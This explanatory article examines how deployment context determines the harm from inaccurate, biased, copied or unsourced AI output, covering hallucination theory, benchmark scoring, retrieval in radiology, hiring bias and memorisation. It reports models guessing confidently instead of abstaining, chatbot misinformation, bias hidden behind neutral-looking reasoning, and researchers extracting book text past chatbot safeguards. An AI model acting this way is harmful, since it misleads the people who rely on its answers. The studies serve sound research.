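# How deployment context determines the harm caused by inaccurate or biased AI outputs

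## What makes the same AI error harmless in one place and serious in another?

Generative AI systems produce some content that is false, biased, copied or wrongly sourced, even when developers add safeguards. How much harm an error causes depends on the deployment context, which includes the task, the users, the checks on the output, the stakes and the scale of use. An invented fact in a list of party ideas wastes a few seconds, while an invented figure in a prescription can injure someone.

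Most systems that write text are built on a large language model, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Developers set the weights by having the model predict passages from a very large collection of writing, then adjust them further, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. They then add a chat window, filters, and perhaps web search. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* (2026), a primer for clinicians, describes the core of this process as predicting the most probable sequence. Probable sentences are often true, but the prediction step does not include checking whether they are.

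### Four kinds of faulty output

An inaccurate output contains a false or misleading statement. Researchers call a plausible falsehood produced by a model a hallucination. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recounts a case in which a customer relied on wrong fare information from Air Canada's chatbot and bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral.

A biased output treats or portrays some people worse than others without good reason. For example, a model might draft warmer job references for men than for women with the same record. Each letter might look fine by itself, and someone would notice the bias only by comparing many of them.

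Plagiarised output presents someone else's words or ideas without credit, such as a draft blog post that contains a newspaper paragraph word for word. Models can do this because they memorise fragments of their training text (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025, *LLM Harms*).

An unsourced output makes a claim that needs support but cites no source, a source that does not exist, or one that does not back the claim. *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, lists fictitious references in academic work as a recurring problem.

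These categories overlap. An invented court case is both inaccurate and unsourced, but plagiarism software can miss it. A fact-checker can also approve a plagiarised paragraph if its claims are true.

### Error, potential harm and realised harm

These faults do not always cause harm, since a user may ignore a wrong answer. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an "AI hazard" as an event in which an AI system could plausibly lead to harm, and an "AI incident" as one in which harm happened. The harms it counts are injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of legally protected rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An incident can involve harm to which a system leads "directly or indirectly", so an event still counts if the harm occurs because a person acted on the output. The protected rights include intellectual property, so a plagiarised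 text can be an incident even if nobody is injured.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who poisoned himself by eating sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. He wanted to remove chloride from his diet and had read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace it. He came to the emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, developed hallucinations, and stayed in hospital for three weeks. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, while the normal maximum is 7.3.

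The output may have been accurate. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, and the doctors thought the answer had probably concerned something like cleaning. The same sentence would have been useful to someone making a cleaning product. When the doctors put the question to ChatGPT 3.5, the reply included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about the purpose. They never saw the man's conversation, so nobody knows how much of the mistake came from the output and how much from his reading of it.

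In response to questions from Live Science for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, pointed to its terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. The terms describe a context the company did not intend, but they didn't stop anyone from using the product in it.

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines two terms that describe this gap. The "intended purpose" is the use that the provider specifies, and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that may result from ordinary human behaviour. The provider develops the system, and the deployer, such as a hospital or an airline, puts it to a particular use. A private person asking about diet at home is not a deployer under the Act, so in the bromide case there was no organisation between the provider and the user to narrow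 the task or add a check.

### Expected harm

The same definitions treat risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. For AI outputs it helps to split the probability into parts, because different people control them:

H = N × p × u × s

Here H is the expected harm over some period and N is the number of outputs that people use. The chance that an output contains an error is p, and u is the chance that someone acts on the error. The average severity of the consequence, once someone has acted, is s.

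In a hypothetical comparison, a brainstorming tool produces 100,000 outputs, of which 10% (10,000) are wrong. Users act on 5% of those errors (500), and each causes 1 unit of harm, so H = 500. A dosing tool, which suggests how much of a drug to give, produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1% (100) are wrong. Staff act on 20% of those errors (20), and each causes 1,000 units of harm, so H = 20,000. The dosing tool does 40 times as much harm even though its error rate is a tenth of the brainstorming tool's.

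The factor of 40 comes from multiplying the ratios. The dosing tool has a tenth of the outputs and a tenth of the error rate, but its users are four times as likely to act on an error, and each error they act on does a thousand times as much harm. The gap is wider per output, at 2 units of harm against 0.005. To reduce the dosing tool's total harm to 500 units, the developers could cut its error rate from 1% to 0.025%, or one error in 4,000 outputs. Alternatively, the hospital could keep the model as it is and improve its checks until staff act on one error in 200 instead of one in five. Which option is cheaper will vary, but a buyer who looks only at the error rate will not consider the second.

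The formula should use the average severity of the errors that staff act on, which can't be measured by testing the model alone. Suppose half of the dosing tool's 100 errors are gross overdoses with a severity of 1,900 and half are small slips with a severity of 100. H is 2,000 if staff catch every overdose but act on 20 of the slips, and 38,000 if they catch every slip but act on 20 of the overdoses. In both cases, p is 1%, u is 20% and the average severity of all 100 errors is 1,000.

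### Features of a setting

People call a use "high-stakes" mostly because of a few features, each of which changes one or more of the factors.

| Feature of the setting | Factor it mainly moves | How |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | s | A wrong dose costs more than a wrong slogan |
| Reversibility | s | An editor can correct a draft, but nobody can take back a drug already given |
| Time to check | u | A user in a hurry is more likely to act on the first answer |
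| The user's expertise | u, and to some extent p | An expert recognises more errors and asks more exact questions |
| Scale | N | One flaw in a widely used tool reaches everyone who relies on it |
| Whether the person harmed chose the tool | u, and who bears the harm | Someone unaware of the tool cannot question its output or decline it |

Lawmakers have arrived at much the same list. *Article 7* of the EU AI Act sets out what the European Commission must consider before adding a use to the Act's high-risk category. The criteria include how widely people use the system, whether a human can override it, how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect and how easily the outcome can be reversed. Under the Act, an outcome that damages health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The man with bromism was stable two weeks after leaving hospital, but his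 poisoning would still not qualify.

Canada's federal government scores its own automated decision systems with a questionnaire, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The score places a project at one of four impact levels, based on how long the decision lasts, how reversible it is, and the context of use. The obligations change as the level rises. An older version of the tool, from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, described the ends of the scale as "reversible and brief" and "irreversible and perpetual".

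Expertise is harder to judge than the table makes it look. The man with bromism had studied nutrition at college, and his doctors report that this background inspired the experiment. He knew enough to form a theory about chloride but did not recognise the danger of bromide, whereas a novice might not have tried the experiment.

The last row of the table is about fairness as well as quantity. Someone who opens a brainstorming tool can see what it is and close it, but a patient may not know that a nurse consulted a model, and an applicant for a public benefit may have no other way to get it. The EU criteria therefore include whether the people affected can reasonably opt out, and whether their age, status, lack of knowledge or economic circumstances put them in a weak position relative to the deployer.

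### What a single number leaves out

H is an average, so very different situations can have the same H. A thousand losses of 20 units and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 20 million both come to 20,000. An organisation can budget for the small losses but might not survive the large one, so risk analysts often keep the whole list of possible outcomes. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as a set of scenarios, each with its own likelihood and consequence. Paté-Cornell, in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, likewise describes risk by the probability distribution of the outcomes.

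Correlated errors can cause a catastrophe even when the average error rate is tolerable. In the dosing example, each output has a 0.2% chance of being wrong and acted on. If the errors are independent, 10,000 outputs will nearly always produce between 7 and 33 such events, and the hospital will notice them regularly. At the opposite extreme, a shared flaw has a 0.2% chance of appearing in any given period of 10,000 outputs, and when it appears, every output is wrong and staff act on all of them. The expected number of events per period is still 20, but nothing happens in 998 periods out of 1,000, and in each of the other two, 10,000 patients get the wrong dose. Real systems fall between these extremes. They are closer to the second when many deployers build on the same model, and a long clean record is then weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

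The sum also does not show who bears the harm. An overall error rate of 1% could mean 0.5% for 95% of patients and 10.5% for the remaining 5%, so a biased system can pass an accuracy test. Errors can also harm someone other than the party that saves money by using the tool. Air Canada argued that its customer should have verified the chatbot's information elsewhere, which would have left the customer with the loss. The tribunal rejected that argument and held the airline responsible.

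H also leaves out benefits. If the dosing tool replaced a manual procedure that had twice the error rate and the same checks, the tool would have halved the harm, but readers could not tell that from H alone.

### Reliability findings of the International AI Safety Report 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, is the widest recent survey of evidence on how real systems behave. Its evidence dates from before December 2025, so any error rates in it are for older models. It leaves out bias and copyright, which the previous edition covered, so it is mainly relevant to inaccurate and unsourced output.

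The paper found that systems had generally become more reliable over the preceding year and were less likely to hallucinate, though mistakes remained common on more complex tasks. This improvement had led to much more commercial use. In the formula, p fell while N rose, so total harm can grow even as answers improve.

They count medical misdiagnoses, mistakes in legal briefs and financial losses among the documented harms. They also cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. That figure measures potential harm, and nobody can convert it into a number of injuries without knowing how often patients or doctors would have acted on the answers.

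Context also affects the error rate. Bengio and colleagues describe systems that do worse on unfamiliar inputs, such as image classifiers that fail when the lighting or background changes. Some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in actual use. A deployer therefore can't assume that the value of p from a developer's test still applies. *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems* also identifies a lack of rigorous validation in real-world applications.

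The authors are most worried about AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves by running code, sending messages or operating other software. When a chatbot makes a mistake, a person usually still has to decide whether to act on it. An agent may already have acted, which pushes u towards 1 unless someone has built in a point where a human can intervene. When several agents share the same underlying model, their failures may also be correlated, although evidence of this in deployed systems was still limited.

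Bengio and colleagues conclude that new training methods and access to tools make failures less likely, but that no combination of methods has yet ensured the high reliability that critical domains require.

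## Why do models state falsehoods, and why do safeguards let some through?

A language model can state falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a paper in Nature, and propose a reason later training hasn't removed the problem. Three of the four authors work or used to work at OpenAI.

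Three chatbots gave wrong answers in November 2025 when asked what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". A correct answer would have been the Production Guild of Great Britain, and "I don't know" would have been acceptable.

Kalai and colleagues trace false answers to both pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and post-training, when developers adjust it further.

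### Why generating is harder than judging

A model can avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know" or by only repeating sentences from a flawless training text. But such a model predicts new text poorly, and the goal of pretraining is to predict text well. The proof that pretraining leads to errors therefore has to show that good predictors make them.

Kalai and colleagues start from a set of plausible statements, some valid and the rest errors. They then imagine a test in which half of the items are valid statements, as frequent as in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. The task is to label each item as valid or not. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are E possible errors, the model's label is "valid" when it gives the statement a probability above 1/E, and "error" otherwise. The theorem links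 the model's mistakes on this test to the falsehoods it generates:

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements and δ (delta) measures how badly calibrated the model is.

The factor of 2 arises because the E errors share half the test equally, so each false statement makes up only 1/(2E) of it. If the model labels one of these statements as valid, it must generate that statement with a probability above 1/E. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the test error.

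The model can also label a true statement as an error. It gives each mislabeled statement a probability of 1/E or less, so together they account for at most V/E of its output. A calibrated model still produces low-probability statements about as often as they occur in the training text, so false statements must make up any part of that share that true ones can't fill.

The correction V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The other correction, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the 1/E cutoff and the share of the training text that does. A small δ is a narrower kind of calibration than a match between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Pretraining tends to make δ small because a large δ leaves an easy improvement to make. For example, if the model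 gave too much total probability to the statements above the cutoff, scaling those probabilities down by the same factor would improve its predictions.

For example, suppose a model has learned nothing about the birthdays in question and spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, just under the cutoff of 1/364, so the model labels every date as an error. It therefore misclassifies the true half of the test, a misclassification rate of 50%. No date has a probability above the cutoff, so δ is zero and the bound is 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

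The well-understood causes of misclassification also cause errors in generated text. One cause is a model badly suited to the task. Some older systems chose each word from only the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", such a system uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, it errs at least half the time. Current models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters awkward. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although there is only one.

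### Facts that appear only once

Another cause of misclassification is that some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn the regularities of spelling, but it can't infer a person's birthday from other facts about them. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's hallucination rate on such arbitrary facts should be at least roughly the "singleton rate", the share of training examples whose question is answered nowhere else in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

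The share of facts that a model has seen only once predicts its errors, an idea that goes back to an estimator by Alan Turing. If 20% of the fish in a catch belong to species that turned up only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next fish will belong to a species not yet in the catch. Similarly, if a large share of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the text has missed many others, and the model can only guess those.

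The full bound holds with a probability of at least 99% and has three corrections:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − δ

Here n is the number of training examples and E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates, perfect calibration and a billion examples, the bound is about 19%. With a million examples it drops to 7.7%, so the rounded version of the result is accurate only for very large training sets. The bound can't be made much stronger, because there is a calibrated method whose error rate is at most about the singleton rate.

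Country capitals appear many times in the training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, yet models often make up false ones. Kalai and colleagues think this may be because the model is poorly suited to the task. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Follow-up experiments that Kalai and colleagues cite largely support the link between hallucination and facts seen only once in training.

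### Which models the bounds cover

The proofs assume that the training text contains no errors and that users' questions resemble those in the training data. The result on arbitrary facts also assumes only one way to write each fact. These assumptions favour the model, and the authors expect more errors where the assumptions don't hold. The result on arbitrary facts further assumes that the answers are random and unrelated to each other, so a model can do better than the singleton rate where facts have a pattern.

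The bound's dependence on calibration matters more for finished products. A developer could train a model to answer "I don't know" to every question about an obscure birthday. The model would then give that answer far more often than it appears in the training text, so δ would be large and the bound would no longer rule out a low error rate. Kalai and colleagues say that models *should* be poorly calibrated in this sense after post-training. Their theorems explain why pretrained models produce falsehoods but don't prove that every chatbot must.

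### How scoring rewards guessing

Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is the better strategy however unlikely it is to succeed.

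On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, the older OpenAI model o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer 2.6%. GPT-5-mini, another older OpenAI model, answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined 63.2%. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher, although it made 3.7 times as many false statements.

Kalai and colleagues found that only one of ten influential benchmarks, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even on WildBench's ten-point scale, "I don't know" could get a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with some hallucinations gets a 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself.

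The arithmetic is hard to dispute. The claim that benchmark scores cause models to keep guessing is less certain, since the paper doesn't compare models trained under different scoring rules. It is still plausible, because developers choose between models and training methods partly by their scores.

At least one prominent ranking now penalises guessing. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, includes a benchmark called AA-Omniscience among the nine in its Intelligence Index, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The benchmark's main score adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and gives zero for abstentions. The penalty doesn't seem to affect the overall ranking much, since OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second in November 2026 despite guessing on most of the questions it could not answer correctly.

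### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience tests factual recall in fields including business, health, law and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were wrong, partly right or not attempted. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the right answer.

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the others are from the company's October results.

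| Model | Developer | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% |

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are false. On the results page *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, for example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model was wrong on about 12% of all questions. It did not get 21% of the questions right, so its hallucination rate is 12 out of 21, or about 57%.

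A model with less knowledge could have a much lower hallucination rate and still produce just as many falsehoods. If it knew 40% of the answers and guessed on 20% of the rest, it too would be wrong on 12% of all questions. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the results page, at 8%. A low rate can simply mean that a model declines to answer most of the questions it doesn't know, and there may be many of them.

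A deployer estimating expected harm needs to know what share of answers are wrong on the questions its own users ask, and none of these rates measures that. They do show that developers have a lot of control over how often a model guesses. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, down from 92% for its predecessor. Accuracy rose only modestly, so most of the improvement must have come from the model declining to answer more often.

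OpenAI reported a far lower figure for the same model. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the launch announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, and OpenAI changed it to 2% within hours. The company said its fixes were meant to give the best estimate of the performance available to users. A buyer who sees both 2% and 51% needs to know which questions each tester asked and what denominator it used.

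### Retrieval

Retrieval-augmented generation supplies facts that a model lacks. A search system finds documents related to the user's question, software adds them to the prompt, and the model answers from them. The model can then give a person's birthday without having memorized it, as long as the date is in the documents. The method fails if the search misses the right document or returns a misleading one, and the model can still misread what it receives.

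In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how much retrieval helps. They built RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 multiple-choice radiology questions with 865 answer options. Before any model ran, a radiologist labelled about a third of the options "high-risk", meaning that acting on them could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. No patients were involved, so a high-risk error represents potential harm.

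The researchers ran 34 models from seven families under six conditions, for a total of 40,800 answers. They measured confidence by asking a model each question repeatedly and checking how often it chose the same option. The last column of the table counts dangerous wrong answers given with at least 80% confidence.

| Condition | What the model received with the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Confident dangerous errors |
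|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Nothing | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Clean evidence | A short explanation by a radiologist | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Conflict evidence | The same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Standard retrieval | Text from a single search of Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Agentic retrieval | A report from several steps of searching Radiopaedia and reasoning | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
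| Maximum context | As many retrieved passages as the model could take | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

The clean evidence cut high-risk errors by 9.4 percentage points. Standard retrieval achieved about a quarter of that reduction, and agentic retrieval less than a fifth. However, the radiologist who wrote the clean evidence knew the correct answer and was explaining why it was correct. Wind and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit, since no hospital could supply such a text for a question it had not yet answered. The gap between the error rates with clean evidence (2.6%) and standard retrieval (9.6%) comes partly from poor search results and partly from the explanation pointing to the answer in a way that an ordinary reference article would not.

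Agentic retrieval produced fewer errors than standard retrieval but more high-risk ones, so a hospital that chose between them by accuracy would pick the one with more potential for harm. On average, models made confident dangerous errors about as often with agentic retrieval as with no documents; 18 models did worse and 14 did better. Filling the prompt with as many passages as possible raised accuracy by only half a point and increased the average time per question from 18 to 27 seconds.

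In the conflict condition, adding a single sentence to good evidence lowered accuracy by 1.6 points but raised high-risk errors by about a third, even though the sentence did not change the correct answer.

Wind and colleagues also found that the condition explained 45% of the variance in high-risk errors, while the model family explained 8%. For accuracy, the figures were 43% and 9%. The researchers conclude that safety depends more on how a hospital deploys a model than on which family it comes from.

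Two of the six conditions used evidence that pointed towards the answer. These two differed most from the others, so they probably account for much of the 45%. "Family" doesn't capture every difference between models, because large and small models from the same family can perform very differently. The calculation puts those differences in the unexplained remainder, which is 43% for high-risk errors. A hospital choosing between ordinary retrieval systems might therefore find that the choice of model matters more than these percentages suggest.

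The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion weights, and the researchers ran them all locally, so the test did not include the commercial models in the AA-Omniscience table. The labels are also uncertain, because a second radiologist who labelled the options independently agreed with the first on the high-risk label for only 59.8% of them. This affects the absolute rates more than the comparison between the six conditions, since they all used the same labels.

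### Consistency checks and voting

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer if asked again. A consistency check therefore asks the same question twice and withholds the answer if the two replies disagree. Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four models that were recent in early 2026. Each model wrote both of its replies and judged whether they matched. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the paper's scores and are accurate to within about one percentage point.

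| Model | Correct, without check | Correct, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check reduced wrong answers by about 30 points and correct answers by 7. Most people who rely on the answers would welcome that trade, but the safer system would rank lower on an accuracy leaderboard. The check also takes three calls to the model instead of one.

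Most of the remaining errors are ones the model repeats. If it has learned something false, or if one wrong answer looks much more plausible than the rest, both replies will contain the same error and pass.

Wind and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from the related method of asking a model the same question up to 20 times and taking the most common answer. Across eight models given no documents, high-risk errors fell from 9.4% to 9.1%. One likely reason is that a majority vote always produces an answer, while the check on SimpleQA could abstain. The radiology models also tended to choose the same wrong option repeatedly, which voting can't correct.

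Groups of three models that answered by majority vote were more accurate than the average of all 34 models. On average, though, they were slightly less accurate than their own best member and made slightly more high-risk errors. With standard retrieval, all three members chose the same wrong option on an average of 6.5% of questions, and on 9% in a group of large, capable models.

The failures were concentrated in a few questions. On each of the 15 worst, more than half of the 34 models made a high-risk error when they had no documents. On the worst question, every model was wrong and 33 chose a high-risk option. A doctor who asked several models that question would have found them in agreement and might have trusted the answer more.

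### Longer reasoning

Many current models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users can often set how much effort the model spends on them. This helps when the answer can be worked out. For example, a model is more likely to count the Ds in a word correctly if it first spells the word one letter at a time. But reasoning can't supply a birthday that was missing from the training text.

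The results for Claude Fable 5.2 on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* fit this. Its accuracy rose from 77% at the high effort setting to 79% at the maximum, and the share of wrong answers fell from about 13% to about 12%. These gains are small, though the comparison doesn't include the model with no reasoning.

More reasoning effort might increase guessing. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 4% at medium effort on the current results page, while the October figure at high effort was 11%. When the model reasons for longer, it may find a plausible answer and give it instead of abstaining. This is only one model, and Artificial Analysis revised its question set in October, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

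### Warnings and confidence scores

A warning leaves the error in place and is meant to make people less likely to act on it. The simplest kind is a fixed notice that the system can make mistakes. Since the same notice appears next to true and false answers, it doesn't help users tell them apart. It works only if people check every answer, which takes up much of the time the tool was meant to save.

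A more selective system would show a warning only when the model's confidence is low. This depends on confidence being lower for wrong answers, especially dangerous ones. Models have often been poor at estimating their own accuracy. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, most models had calibration errors above 70% in mid-2025, according to Kalai and colleagues. They also point out that good calibration is not enough, because a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. They suggest that it may be better to withhold the answer from users who ignore such warnings.

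In the radiology test, the models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were dangerous. When the models had no documents, their average confidence was 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. Clean evidence made high-risk errors much rarer, but average confidence in the remaining ones was still 85.4%.

Suppose a hospital had shown a warning whenever a model's confidence fell below 80%. Judging by the averages Wind and colleagues report, about two-thirds of the high-risk errors would have appeared without a warning when the models had no documents, and more than three-quarters when they used agentic retrieval.

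## Why are outputs biased, copied or wrongly sourced?

A model that produces only true sentences could still rank job applicants unfairly, copy someone's paragraph or cite a page that doesn't support the claim. Making it decline to answer more often would do little to fix these faults. Retrieval can make copying more likely, because it adds other people's text to the prompt.

### How bias gets into a model

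Pretraining rewards a model for matching the statistics of its training text, including patterns in how people write about each other. If the text calls engineers "he" more often than "she", a model that predicts well will do the same. Training doesn't distinguish a stereotype from a rule of grammar, since both help to predict the next word. The text also covers some groups less than others. Facts about a small community are more likely to appear only once, and the argument of Kalai and colleagues implies that a model will probably make more errors about such facts.

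Human ratings can add further bias. Developers often train a second model to predict which of two answers a rater would prefer, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Suppose 55% of raters prefer formal English to a regional dialect. The predicted score will be slightly higher for formal English, and a model trained to maximize that score may use formal English nearly 100% of the time. Ratings can also reduce bias, such as when raters mark down stereotypes. But a rater who compares two answers to the same prompt can't see how the model would have responded if the prompt had described a different applicant.

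A name, pronoun or college in the prompt can then trigger these learned associations and shift the answer, even if the user never mentions race or gender.

### Why a model can pass a bias test and fail in use

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to decide which job applicants to interview. They used real information technology résumés and changed only the names, to make the same résumé appear to come from a Black or a white applicant, or from a man or a woman. Any gap in interview rates therefore came from the name. Each prompt also included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

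With a short prompt, the racial gap was below 2 percentage points in all four open models the researchers tested. They then added details a real employer might include: a company name, a location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. For one model, Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. With text from Meta's careers page, three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

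The gaps favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Historical discrimination in the training text would probably produce the opposite, so skewed text alone is a poor explanation. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was the cause, but the gaps remained after they deleted it. Later training or the anti-discrimination instructions may have caused them. The main results can't separate these two explanations, because every prompt contained such an instruction.

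The selective prompt might have exposed an existing preference. Suppose a name adds a small bonus to an applicant's score. If nearly all applicants score far above or far below the cutoff, the bonus changes almost no decisions, so a bias test with such easy cases can miss it. If the employer raises the cutoff close to many applicants' scores, the same bonus changes many decisions.

Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so reading it would not have revealed the bias. Removing names would not be enough to prevent bias, because models also favoured applicants whose résumés listed an alumni group from Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those with one from Georgetown or Emory.

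The researchers had more success changing the model's internal calculations. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. They averaged the activations for text about each of two groups, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction, u, that tracks race or gender. They then moved every activation v to the midpoint b between the groups along that direction:

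v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If the two groups average 2 and 6 along u, then b is 4. Activations at 2.5 and 5.5 both move to 4, so the model can no longer use that difference. The remaining gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method needs access to the model's internals, which an employer who rents a commercial model doesn't have.

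These models are now old, and the test covered only two racial groups and two genders, typically without a detailed job description, so the exact gaps are a poor guide to bias in a current hiring tool. They are still a good reason for employers to test a tool with their own prompts, including the company description and the selection rule, instead of relying on the provider's general bias score.

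### How models memorise text

Each time a passage appears in the training text, training makes the model slightly more likely to predict each of its words from the words before it. For a famous opening chapter or a popular lyric, this can happen thousands of times. A small increase in the probability of each word makes an exact copy of a long passage much more likely. If the model gives each correct next word a 90% probability, it will reproduce a 50-word passage exactly about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per word, that rises to about 61%.

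*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measured memorisation of books in models whose weights anyone can download. Meta's Llama 3 models had memorised some popular books about ten times as heavily as the researchers' worst-case estimate. Commercial chatbots have extra safeguards against copying, but Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues still obtained near-verbatim book text from four of them in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). Most attempts yielded 10% of a book or less.

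Output filters are good at catching long verbatim copies, which they find by comparing runs of words in the answer with an index of protected texts. They miss paraphrases, which can reproduce a whole argument without sharing a long run of words with the original. To catch a paraphrase, a checker has to find the right source among millions and then judge whether the ideas match.

### Copied ideas in new words

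Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to check 50 AI-written research documents for plagiarism. Thirty-six were new proposals that the researchers generated with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 14 were examples that two earlier projects had published to show what AI could do. The experts looked for methods that matched one or two earlier papers step by step, or that took a large part from two or three papers without credit. The researchers then emailed those papers' authors to verify the experts' claims.

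The source papers' authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents (24%). The figure is 36% if it includes cases where the researchers could not reach those authors. One proposal closely followed a published paper's method but renamed its terms, for example calling a weighted adjacency matrix a "resonance graph". Experts in the earlier project had read that proposal without noticing the copying, probably because their task was to rate its novelty and feasibility, not to look for a source.

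The model may have copied from its prompt as well as from memory. The system behind the new proposals searched for related papers and gave them to the model before asking it for ideas. The system's plagiarism check removed only about 1% of proposals.

Gupta and Pruthi tested such checks by having GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers. They ran 36 of the copies through OpenScholar, an academic search system, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector.

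| Detector | Share of plagiarised proposals caught |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given the source paper | 89.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the source paper | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o, with a search for similar papers | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a search for similar papers | 51.3% |
| OpenScholar | 0% |
| Turnitin | 0% |

The models could usually recognise a copy when they were given the original, so the main difficulty is finding it. Every proposal in this test was plagiarised, so the table doesn't show how often a detector would wrongly flag a proposal as plagiarised.

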